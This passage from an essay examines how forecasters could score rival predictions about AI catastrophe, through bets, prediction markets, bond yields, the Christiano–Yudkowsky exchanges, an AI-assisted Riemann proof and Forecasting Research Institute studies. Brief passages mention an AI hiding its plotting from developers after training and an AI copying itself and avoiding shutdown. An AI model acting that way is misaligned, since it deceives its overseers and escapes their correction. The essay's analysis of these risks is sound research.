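Suppose Ann gives the moratorium a 20 percent chance of passing. She thinks people have an 80 percent chance of surviving if it passes and a 30 percent chance if it fails, so their overall chance is 40 percent. A ticket that pays $1 if it passes costs 20 cents. If she saves the 20 cents instead, she has a 40 percent chance of living to use them, so they are worth 8 cents to her today. The ticket is worth 16 cents, because there is a 16 percent chance that the moratorium passes and she survives. Lermen's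 reasoning works, since the ticket beats saving at any price below 40 cents, which is twice the probability she actually gives the moratorium.

If she would otherwise spend the 20 cents today, they are worth 20 cents to her, and she loses by buying a ticket worth 16 cents. The variant therefore suits pessimists who are still saving, but not those who take Caplan's advice to enjoy their last years.

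It also fails to settle the original argument. Ben might take the other side only because he knows more about Congress, and an onlooker who sees Ann pay 35 cents cannot tell whether she fears extinction or is optimistic about legislation. It is even unclear which side someone who fears extinction should take, because governments might pass a moratorium only once the danger had become extreme. One commenter added that the bet gives other people a financial reason to block the policy Ann wants. Bets on events short of catastrophe have a stronger use, which does not depend on how people value money they would not live to spend.

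### Why markets underprice catastrophe

The same reasoning distorts the prices in prediction markets, where people trade $1 tickets like Ann's. Suppose traders care about money only while they are alive. A catastrophe has probability p, and a trader has a chance s of surviving it. A buyer at price x gains 1 − x if the catastrophe comes and the buyer survives, which has probability ps. If there is no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − p, the buyer loses x. The dead neither gain nor lose. These balance when

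x = ps ÷ (ps + 1 − p)

If p is 20 percent and s is one half, the price is 11 cents, though every trader believes the true chance is 20 percent. This is because the price is the probability of the catastrophe given that the trader survives. Anyone who knew s could calculate p from the price, except in the case of extinction, where s is zero and so the price is zero whatever p is.

Real traders differ in what they think would survive a catastrophe and in what their winnings would be worth afterward. An Australian trader said that Australia's government might still function after a nuclear war, which would make a ticket on the war worth more there than in most places, except that the market pays in US dollars.

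Tickets on events that make survival more likely have the opposite bias in their prices, as with Ann's moratorium ticket. One blogger tried to estimate the effect for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would interrupt the supply of advanced chips and delay dangerous AI. With a 3 percent chance of extinction that year, a 9-cent ticket on the invasion should have cost about 9.3 cents. Over a single year, the distortion is usually too small to notice.

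### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson proposed trading something that becomes more valuable as the end approaches. In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined a permanently occupied shelter in a mine, staffed by experts and stocked with years of food and power. Half of its 80 places would go to people who could live by hunting or farming, and amateurs could buy tickets to stay in another 30 for fixed periods. Speculators who expected a disaster in a given month would bid up that month's tickets, and they could sell at a profit before the disaster happened.

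Ticket prices would also rise and fall with interest rates and general wealth. So *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a later Overcoming Bias post, pairs each refuge with an equally plain resort nearby that offers little protection. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket then indicates the danger. Hanson priced a shelter for 36 people, with four years of supplies, at $2 million, or less than $14,000 per person per year.

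Suppose a stay at the resort is worth $100 to Ann, and the chance of disaster during the stay is one in a thousand. The refuge would raise her chance of living through a disaster by 80 percentage points, and she values her life at $1 million. The protection is worth 0.001 × 0.8 × $1,000,000, or $800, so she would pay $900 for the refuge and the ratio is 9. An outsider could not calculate the one-in-a-thousand chance from that ratio without knowing how much buyers value their lives.

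Hanson mainly wanted to compare ratios with each other, which avoids much of this difficulty. He proposed one set of tickets valid only if a government starts a particular programme, such as an attempt to engineer the climate, and another set valid only if it does not. If a refuge ticket trades for nine resort tickets in the first set and six in the second, traders think the programme makes disaster more likely.

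Hanson would sell each place several times over, ranking the buyers by priority, in case some fail to arrive in time. He granted that the managers might refuse to honour tickets in a crisis, but thought this would distort the advice only if refusal were more likely under one policy than the other. A reader thought that those in power would confiscate the tickets. *futarchy xrisks and near misses* objects that people are very irrational about such risks and that a market could do little to correct this. The objection seems right for rare disasters, since a trader who ignores a yearly risk of one in a thousand will make money almost every year.

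The scheme fails for the AI disaster that Yudkowsky describes. Fox observes that refuge tickets matter only if shelters help, holders have time to reach a shelter and someone still honours the tickets. If everyone on Earth dies within seconds, the mine is no safer than the hotel, so the ratio stays at 1 however likely the disaster is.

### Do interest rates reveal fear of catastrophe?

Interest rates would change if millions of pessimists stopped saving, though one alone has no effect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of either extreme growth or extinction should raise real rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be rich soon or to die soon, and when savings are scarcer, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

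In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly risk of extinction, and expected growth multiplied by a number, often about 2, that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. One more percentage point of yearly extinction risk adds about one point to the rate. The effect also depends on the length of the bond. If everyone believed there was a 20 percent chance of extinction within five years and no risk after that, the rate on a five-year bond should rise by more than 4 points, but the rate on a 30-year bond by less than 1.

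In 2023 this looked like strong evidence against early AI of either kind. In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues took low 30- to 50-year rates as a sign that either such AI was far off or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited real rates from that May of 1.2 percent for one year and 1.6 percent for 30 years, and called the one-year rate utterly at odds with human-level AI in the next 20 years.

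Rates have since risen a good deal. In an interview recorded in March, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent. He called it the highest in 20 or 25 years, but nowhere near what he would expect if investors believed in 30 percent growth. The German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026) put it at 3.19 percent by 23 November, and the five-year rate at 2.58 percent. The ten-year rate had risen about one percentage point in a year to 2.78 percent, compared with a record of 4.41 percent in January 2000. If most investors put the yearly risk of catastrophe at about 15 percent, the level at which Colbourn's bets break even, the five-year rate would be several times higher.

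The rise in bond yields has more ordinary explanations than fear of extinction. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) quotes investors who blame heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar firms had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) attributes higher yields mainly to a strong economy, driven in large part by AI spending. It also reports that two-year yields rose more than twice as much as 30-year yields over the year. Growing fear of imminent doom would produce that pattern, but so would expecting the central bank to raise rates soon, and traders put the chance of a rate increase in December at about 95 percent.

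A more direct test is to watch bonds when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. On the simple theory, news of faster AI should have pushed yields up.

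If the simple theory is right, each release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and an abundance so great that money loses its use. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 percentage points, which is hard to believe because the yearly chance would have to have been at least 2.9% before the first release.

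Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether such outcomes could be the whole story, using a ratio of prices much as Hanson did. They divided the price of an ordinary bond by that of an inflation-protected bond due on the same date. Neither is worth anything after extinction, so the chance of extinction cancels out of the ratio. At longer maturities the ratio moved too, which means that something other than the chance of an extreme outcome was changing. (Hanson's ratio can detect a disaster because a refuge ticket is still useful in one.)

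The fall in yields may depend on which models an economist counts. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

Good news about AI could also lower yields without making anyone gloomier. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would raise US tax revenue a lot and government spending only slightly, making government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear matching change in the price of insurance against a US default, which is some evidence against this. Caleb Maresca has a model in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero (his abstract appears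 in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In another model, households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and one-year rates climb to between 10 and 16 percent. Because respectable models predict such different rates, an observed rate of 3 percent is weak evidence about what investors expect from AI.

Even the original theory could not have settled the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because interest rates would rise whether investors came to expect Christiano's boom or Yudkowsky's sudden end. Halperin notes that extinction risk should lower share prices, while faster growth might or might not raise them.

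## Which earlier events would tell the worldviews apart?

To score their disagreement before any catastrophe, Christiano and Yudkowsky needed an event to which their worldviews gave clearly different probabilities. Neither man gains credit from an event that both views considered equally likely, however dramatic it is.

The difference also has to come from the part of each worldview that concerns the catastrophe. Yudkowsky expects slow growth partly because he thinks governments stop people from using new technology. Ten years of slow growth would support his opinion of governments. But someone could share that opinion and still expect AI to improve gradually and do no great harm, so slow growth would be weak evidence that AI will kill everyone suddenly.

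### The candidates of 2021

The two men spent several days in September 2021 looking for such events. They had help from the researchers Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, who shared much of Christiano's view.

| Event | Whose view it would favour | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training one AI model costs over $50 billion | Christiano's, slightly | No known case |
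| Training one AI model costs $10 trillion | Christiano's, strongly | Has not happened |
| Ordinary good programmers earn $20 million a year | Christiano's | Has not happened |
| A small team's idea cuts computing needs tenfold in a crowded field | Yudkowsky's | Disputed claims |
| One discovery causes a sudden drop in a loss curve for programming or hard mathematics | Yudkowsky's | Fast progress in mathematics, cause unclear |
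| A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis before the economy speeds up | Yudkowsky's | Happened in November 2026, with human help |

Yudkowsky volunteered the first three. He said that once spending on a single AI project passed $50 billion, an onlooker should start to suspect that Christiano's worldview was right. He guessed that at $10 trillion the likelihood ratio might be 20 to 1 in Christiano's favour, which would be 4.3 bits, over four times what Yudkowsky later won on the Olympiad. He thought that Christiano, in return for these concessions, should describe something that would make Christiano worry that Yudkowsky's worldview was right.

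But Christiano did not predict the two most extreme events either. He mentioned $10 trillion as a rough total for the whole effort of building transformative AI, including chip factories and research. In a later comment, he said he didn't expect anyone to spend that much on training one model until after people had faced the danger from AI. He also never expected many programmers to earn even $10 million a year. So Yudkowsky's ratio of 20 to 1 compared his own view with an incorrect guess at Christiano's.

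Christiano suggested softer versions, such as a $1 billion training run, and thought he gave them a much higher probability than Yudkowsky did. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2024 that models costing about that much were already in training. Christiano may deserve some credit for this, but nobody can calculate how much because Yudkowsky never gave a probability. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered a few star AI researchers pay packages worth over $100 million, but Yudkowsky had excluded such cases in advance by saying that the best and luckiest people already earned $20 million.

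Christiano's prediction about computing was riskier. He expected clever ideas to matter less as a field grows, and said he would be surprised if any single innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing. Yudkowsky expected more advances as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Christiano read the results in the original transformer paper as roughly a hundredfold saving for translation from English to German and a tenfold saving for French. He accepted that this counted against his view, but expected such large gains to become rarer. He said he would call it "a significant strike" against himself if DeepMind beat Google Brain, another of Google's AI labs, by a factor of ten on translation within a year.

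A fair test of this prediction needs a task that many people are working on, a rival system from the same date, and honest figures for each side's computing. Yudkowsky doubted that companies would ever release such figures for expensive models. A reader of *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), a transcript of their conversation, thought that DeepL, a small translation company, was already an example because it had beaten Google with far less data, computing and staff. The reader then checked several studies and found that one rated Google higher, one rated DeepL higher and one rated them equal. Another reader suspected that Google had little reason to spend money on improving its translator. If so, a small company's success would be consistent with Christiano's view, since he expects jumps where few people are trying.

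A similar argument began in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost less than $6 million. Amodei replied that V3 only came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly savings. The age of those models matters because Christiano's prediction was about beating contemporaries.

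Shulman proposed a test based on loss curves. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts its data, and it usually falls smoothly as developers add computing power. Shulman said that "huge kinks" in the curves for programming, or for problems from the Putnam mathematics contest, would favour Yudkowsky's view. The kinks would have to come from one local discovery with far more impact than the transformer, not from greater spending. Yudkowsky was surprised that anyone on Christiano's side would accept this test. He agreed that such kinks were much more likely if his own view was right, but he did not predict any within three years.

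According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September 2026. This rapid progress looks more like Yudkowsky's world than like steady improvement. But Shulman's test depends on the cause of the progress, and the number of solved problems doesn't show whether it came from one brilliant discovery or a lot of extra computing.

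Yudkowsky said that his worldview "permits but does not mandate" several strange possibilities. Forecasters can still win or lose points on such events if they assign them probabilities. Suppose Yudkowsky gave a kink by some date a 10 percent chance and Christiano gave it 1 percent. Relative to Christiano, Yudkowsky would gain 3.3 bits if the kink came and lose 0.14 bit if it didn't. If he gave no probabilities, he would lose nothing when events he had permitted didn't happen.

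Christiano also named signs that would make him doubt his own view, including AI that looked very capable but added little value, and slow growth of the AI industry. The industry has grown fast. The Hindustan Times article reports that Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was the largest in history. However, Christiano had said that slow growth would count in Yudkowsky's favor even though Yudkowsky did not predict it, so fast growth earns Christiano only modest credit. When Christiano mentioned his own AI shares in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that he believed Nate Soares, a colleague with similar views, had bought some too.

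### Why good tests were hard to find

Both men thought the present fitted their views, and both forecast the near future by extending trends, so even a prediction that sounded distinctive could turn out to be shared once somebody collected the data. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to beating every human at it, as he thought had happened with Go compared with chess. He imagined that if he tried to bet on this, somebody would gather the times for past tasks, Christiano would extend the shortening trend, and they would both forecast the same number.

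Cotra tried to get round this by suggesting a bet on how many benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance) in a basket would rise above trend within two or three years. This suited Yudkowsky in one way, because he expected surprises but didn't know where they would come. But he worried about how to define a break in a trend. He also thought benchmark scores would tend to stay on trend because developers aim at them, even if the scores stopped reflecting real ability. He trusted people's impressions of a model's intelligence more, but these are harder to bet on.

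Yudkowsky also asked Christiano for the least impressive thing that could not happen before world output had doubled in four years. Christiano answered that he ruled out only things that would themselves have caused the doubling. Yudkowsky called this "overly valid", because it followed so directly from Christiano's premise that it gave them nothing to test. He wanted something that Christiano's view allowed but made less likely.

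#### Tests that only one side can win

Several candidate events could support Christiano's worldview but never Yudkowsky's. If Tesla were getting ready to build a factory that could copy itself, including its chips and solar panels, Yudkowsky would agree that we live in the world Christiano describes. But if Tesla never does, Christiano can keep saying, until the world ends, that it will happen later.

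The test is one-sided because it has no date. Suppose Christiano had given such a factory a 10 percent chance by the end of 2026 and Yudkowsky had given it 2 percent. If there were no factory by then, Yudkowsky would gain 0.12 bits. By Bayes' rule, if an event would favour one forecaster, its absence by the agreed date must favour the other. But the gain is tiny when both consider the event unlikely, and Christiano was not predicting most of these things for the next few years.

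In a later exchange, Christiano gave a 25 percent chance that, before 2045, the world would have four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent because of automation. Yudkowsky could win the bet early if there was clearly no time left for four such years. This might happen if output grew by 50 percent in one year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before. Christiano admitted that the terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky would find it very hard to win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

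#### Could any bet resolve in time?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, suspected that no earlier event could tell the worldviews apart. As he understood it, Yudkowsky believed in a single underlying ability, something like general intelligence, that humans have and chimpanzees lack. AI would jump from lacking it to having it at human level or above. Christiano believed in a series of more and more general skills, each with a bit more impact than the last. Until AI acquired Yudkowsky's special ability, both men would expect much the same things. Shah concluded that, if this summary was accurate, they did not "really get to make a bet that resolves before the end times". He did expect them to disagree about timing, since Yudkowsky thought the end would come before there were factories that build factories.

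A reader of the *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* transcript replied that the views still differ weakly on earlier events. Yudkowsky has specific reasons to expect a sudden change when AI becomes general, but he also thinks that technology often advances by sudden discoveries. This broader belief implies more breaks in trends along the way, which people can check for without waiting for the end.

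I think the reader was right, though evidence of this kind loses much of its force on the way to the question about catastrophe.

Suppose an onlooker gives a sudden AI takeover a 60 percent chance if technologies often advance in jumps, and a 30 percent chance if they rarely do. She thinks the two cases equally likely, so her overall probability is 45 percent. Then some field makes a jump that is four times as likely if jumps are common as if they are rare. This is worth 2 bits on the question of jumps, and she now thinks it 80 percent likely that they are common. But her probability of a sudden takeover rises only from 45 to 54 percent, which is about half a bit.

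### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky thought a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, while the economy was still growing as usual. In Christiano's account, AI becomes powerful as it becomes profitable, which doesn't specifically predict a proof that earns almost nothing. Yudkowsky also suspected that an AI might manage the proof without having all the abilities of an AI that could end the world. He could then win the argument with "a year or two left on the timeline".

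Christiano tentatively gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about ten years. The outcome would support Yudkowsky's worldview if the proof came first and Christiano's if the growth did. Both events could happen long before any catastrophe.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that it was valid. World output is growing by only about 3 percent a year, so the proof came first.

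#### How many bits for Yudkowsky?

The answer depends on which of three probabilities an onlooker uses for Yudkowsky. Christiano's is one third throughout.

| Yudkowsky's probability | His gain from the proof | His loss if growth had come first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.26 bit | 0.15 bit |
| 65% | 0.96 bit | 0.93 bit |
| 90% | 1.43 bits | 2.74 bits |

Yudkowsky gave the 40 and 65 percent figures himself, but they were for a proof before the end of the world, which is a slightly different event. He said "maybe 65%" if the end was relatively far off and 40 percent if it was only about five years away, because people would then have less time to get round to the problem. The 90 percent figure was Christiano's guess at Yudkowsky's probability of a proof before a few years of AI-driven growth of 7 percent.

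These numbers can all fit one worldview. Suppose Yudkowsky had given a 45 percent chance to the proof coming first, 5 percent to fast growth coming first, and 50 percent to the world ending before either. His chance of a proof before the end would be about 45 percent. But if a bet on which comes first is cancelled when the world ends before either, his chance of winning on the proof would be 45 out of the remaining 50, or 90 percent. He would be confident in that bet mainly because he did not expect fast growth, which is how Yudkowsky himself explained it.

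The 1.43-bit figure has the weakest basis, because Yudkowsky never accepted the 90 percent. He worried that growth might reach 7 percent without much help from AI, and wanted another forecaster's estimate of that risk before he would bet even at 80 percent.

An onlooker who uses the 65 percent figure because the world has now lasted more than five years should also deduct points from Yudkowsky for whatever probability he gave to an end within five years. If he considered near and distant ends equally likely, his overall probability was 52.5 percent, and the proof is worth about 0.66 bit.

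Even Yudkowsky's 0.66 bit may be too much. The two men never agreed on a bet, and Yudkowsky asked whether one third was Christiano's real probability or only an upper limit. He wondered whether a formal bet was premature, and asked Christiano to agree only that an early proof "sounds more Eliezerverse than Paulverse". Two days later Christiano said that a proof would not be very surprising, because an obvious approach seemed to be working and he expected 7 percent growth to come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first. If Christiano's considered probability was one half, Yudkowsky's gain falls to 0.07 bit.

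Most of Yudkowsky's advantage also came from his doubts about growth, so the proof supports his view that the economy absorbs new technology slowly more than it supports his view that AI will become dangerous suddenly.

#### Was the proof automated?

Christiano had specified an automated proof, but a human chose the approach to this one. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. One step in Stepanov's method borrows from calculus in a way that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced that step with a series of transformations, and Claude determined the length of the series. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. In a statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician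 Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he writes that he "guided us to the right situation" before Claude left him behind.

The computer checks establish that the proof is correct, but not who thought of it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the people who ran the checks confirmed that the theorem in the files is the real Riemann hypothesis and that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions. The article also describes about six weeks of collaboration, in which Alpöge directed the search and Claude did a growing share of the work.

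The proof counts if "automated" means that an AI did the hardest parts. If it means that nobody guided the AI, the event has not happened, and a clean test may now be impossible because later systems can learn from the published proof. Christiano and Yudkowsky never said which they meant. The looser meaning seems closer to the test's purpose, which was to compare AI's abilities with its economic effects so far. Still, Alpöge's part in the work fits Christiano's view slightly better than a proof by Claude alone would have, because Christiano expected people working with AI to make faster progress than AI alone for some time.

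The suddenness of the result is some evidence for Yudkowsky. Some forecasters had until recently expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested only a month earlier that humans and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. A weaker result did come first, as Christiano would expect. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, an important step towards the full one. But that was only six weeks before the full proof, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

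Christiano could have excused a jump like this in 2021, when few people were working on AI for mathematics. That excuse is weaker now that two of the richest AI companies are competing to solve famous problems, though proving theorems still earns little money.

### A more systematic search

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, used more people and a formal method to look for events that would tell the worldviews apart. AI experts and skilled forecasters had still disagreed widely after its earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's adversarial collaboration with 22 participants, a project in which opponents jointly design a test of their disagreement.

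The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12 percent. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups discussed the arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

To measure how useful a question is, each participant estimates the chance of a yes, and the chance of catastrophe given a yes and given a no. Suppose Ann thinks catastrophe is 20 percent likely, and would say 22 percent after a yes and 18 percent after a no. Ben's figures are 0.1, 0.55 and 0.05 percent. Ann thinks a yes is 50 percent likely, and Ben thinks it is 10 percent likely. If an onlooker uses the midpoint, 30 percent, the gap between Ann's and Ben's estimates of catastrophe should shrink on average from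 19.9 percentage points to about 19.

That is close to the best the real participants managed. Learning the answer to one of their top questions would narrow the 20-point gap by about 1 percentage point on average. Neither group had moved much towards the other by the end of the project.

The question was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress produced no such ability.

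Percentage points make the sceptics' changes of mind look smaller than they are. In the example, a yes would widen the gap between Ann and Ben to 21.45 points, because Ann's probability would rise by 2 points and Ben's by less than half a point. But Ben's odds of catastrophe would more than quintuple, and the gap between their odds would narrow from 8.0 bits to 5.7. A question that looks almost useless in percentage points could therefore be a good test of Ben's view.

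Even so, the study suggests that Shah's worry applies to more people than Christiano and Yudkowsky. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two groups disagreed mainly about the long run, and that different expectations for the years before 2030 explained little of the gap. The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would, within a thousand years, cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent. Part of their disagreement was about when things would go wrong and how badly, and a test in 2030 can hardly settle that.

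In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin et al., 2024), the institute then looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters about which events would significantly change their estimates of the risk. A conditional tree arranges such events in branches. An expert might first estimate how likely some AI incident is by 2030, then how likely a treaty is with and without the incident, and finally how likely extinction is at the end of each branch. The interviews produced 75 questions.

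Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their own estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the questions from the trees that resolved in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. However, popular questions are a weak comparison, since people mostly choose them for other reasons. The panel was also small and probably sceptical. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, so a question that would greatly change one group's estimates might barely change the other's.

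## What can bets on doomsday machines and safety measures show?

A forecast that a weapon will kill everyone combines a claim about what is physically possible with a claim about what people will do. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that there is a 50 percent chance that such a weapon is possible. If it is, Ann gives a 40 percent chance that some government will build and use it, and Ben gives 2 percent. Their forecasts of catastrophe are then 20 percent and 1 percent. Proof that the weapon is possible would raise their forecasts to 40 percent and 2 percent, but it wouldn't show who is right. To find that out, they need evidence about how governments treat dangers.

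An estimate of a technology's danger can easily leave out whether people would deploy it. In a September 2021 conversation between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Rob Bensinger imagined an alien who announced in 1800 that new physics would allow bombs that could level cities. He and Shah discussed how likely the first such bomb was to ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. Shah started at about 5 percent, supposing that 1 in 20 past technologies had made a comparable jump. He mentioned that people might not deploy the bomb, but set that question aside.

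Christiano also distinguished between the two kinds of claim when he and Yudkowsky argued about whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an elephant. He said the question had more to do with their disagreement about the nature of AI than with the one about "civilizational inadequacy", Yudkowsky's term for the failure of societies to do things that would plainly benefit them.

### How careless are people?

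Yudkowsky expects people to handle danger very badly. He told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, that he expected developers to celebrate if their AI openly plotted against them and then stopped after more training. He said they would fail to suspect that it had learned to hide its plans. Someone with access to the developers' records could check this prediction well before any catastrophe.

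Most of Yudkowsky's pessimism is harder to turn into a bet. In an exchange with Christiano, Cotra, Shulman and others about whether researchers would keep finding big improvements, he said that civilization had "mental problems that I do not understand well enough to predict". Someone who expects folly without knowing which kind has to spread their probability over many possible mistakes, and gets little credit for any one of them. Shulman answered in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* that past economic growth and AI progress already include "a normal rate of insanity and screwups". Extending those trends therefore allows for an ordinary amount of folly.

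Yudkowsky thought machine translation was within reach but that people might keep failing to notice this for an arbitrarily long time. In reply, Christiano asked why the same neglect wouldn't delay transformative AI. Careless people can overlook dangerous inventions as easily as useful ones, so a low opinion of governments does not by itself imply that one of them will build a doomsday machine.

### Kahn's machine and the Soviet one

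The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He supposed that for perhaps $10 billion a country could bury a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Sensors around the country would send signals to a computer, which would set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on national territory. An enemy who knew this would never attack.

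Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. He judged that a doomsday machine did well on everything except control, but he rejected it for that reason, because one mistake would kill everybody and no one could intervene. Almost everyone he asked rejected it too, although he had worried that some colonel would hear of the idea and order one. The exceptions were a few scientists and engineers who cared too much about deterrence alone.

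In 1960, someone who thought states were prudent would have expected them to refuse to build a machine that removed their own power to stop a war, and to keep people in charge of anything similar. Someone who thought states were careless would have expected rivalry and military routine to produce an automatic trigger sooner or later, probably with poor safeguards.

The Soviet Union put its Perimeter system into service in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it worked. Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. A few officers in a deep bunker would then watch for a loss of contact with the leadership and for signs of nuclear explosions, which sensors would detect by measuring light, radiation and ground shaking. If the officers saw both, they were to launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

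| | Kahn's machine | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Kill everyone | Order retaliation with existing missiles |
| In peacetime | Armed | Waiting for leaders to switch it on |
| Final decision | A computer | Officers in a bunker |
| Publicity | The enemy must know | Secret until after the Cold War |

Perimeter is therefore a poor match for Kahn's definition. The Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, which would have been much closer, but the leadership rejected it. The case for calling Perimeter a doomsday machine depends on what it could have set off. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear war plans, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the American and Soviet arsenals together already amounted to one, because smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and starve most of humanity. By that definition, a doomsday machine existed before Perimeter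 was built.

The definition of a doomsday machine determines who would have won a bet on one. Suppose the prudent view gave a 2 percent chance that a state would build Kahn's machine by 1990, and the careless view gave 15 percent. As far as anyone knows, no state did, so the prudent view gains 0.2 bits. Now suppose the bet was on whether a state would let a few officers launch its missiles after its leaders had died, and the prudent view gave this 20 percent and the careless view 60. The careless view then gains 1.6 bits. The prudent view might earn some of that back on whether the trigger in such a system would be fully automatic.

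It is also unclear that Perimeter was careless. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, argued that it made war by mistake less likely. A leader who saw an uncertain warning of attack could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real. Without it, he might have felt he had to fire at once. This would also explain the secrecy, which makes no sense if the purpose was to frighten Washington. If Yarynich was right, the prudent view should have given Perimeter a fairly high probability, and much of the 1.6 bits disappears. (Choosing these probabilities after the fact is risky, and fair bets about the past need rules of their own.)

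### Shulman's two pandemic bets

Bets on pandemics test the same views of human competence, and many people survive to settle them. In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Shulman said he had lost an even-odds bet on whether the United States would control Covid-19 under Trump. He said he had won another, that vaccine approval and deployment would be faster and more successful than ever before because demand was so high. He did not give the terms of either bet.

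Shulman's loss is some evidence against trusting the American government to contain a fast-moving danger. The evidence is weak, because betting at even odds suggests he was not very confident. If he gave containment a 60 percent chance and his opponent gave it 40 percent, the opponent gained 0.58 bit. The result also depended on both the government's competence and the difficulty of the task, so even a good government might have failed to contain a very contagious virus.

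"Control" could also mean many things. The economist David Henderson and his friend Charley Hooper avoided that ambiguity in March 2020 by betting on the number of American deaths, but as Henderson reported on Econlib, they still had to allow for people who died with the virus but not of it. They waited until the official count reached 133,844, when both agreed that the disease itself had killed at least 100,000, and Hooper conceded. Their bet had a clear winner, but a death toll is little help in working out which institution failed, and a bet on whether hospitals could get tests by a given date would be more useful for that.

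The vaccine bet tested a narrower question, whether strong demand could speed up an industry that Shulman placed among the most regulated tenth of the economy. It did, since regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists identified the virus. This had been uncertain in July 2020, when traders on one play-money market gave a 59 percent chance that approval would come only after March 2021, and those on another gave mass production before January only a 20 percent chance, as Fortune (2020) reported. If emergency authorisation counted as approval, someone who had given 80 percent to approval by the end of March scored almost one bit more than the first market. If only full approval counted, the outcome that traders on that market thought more likely happened, because the American regulator first granted full approval in August 2021.

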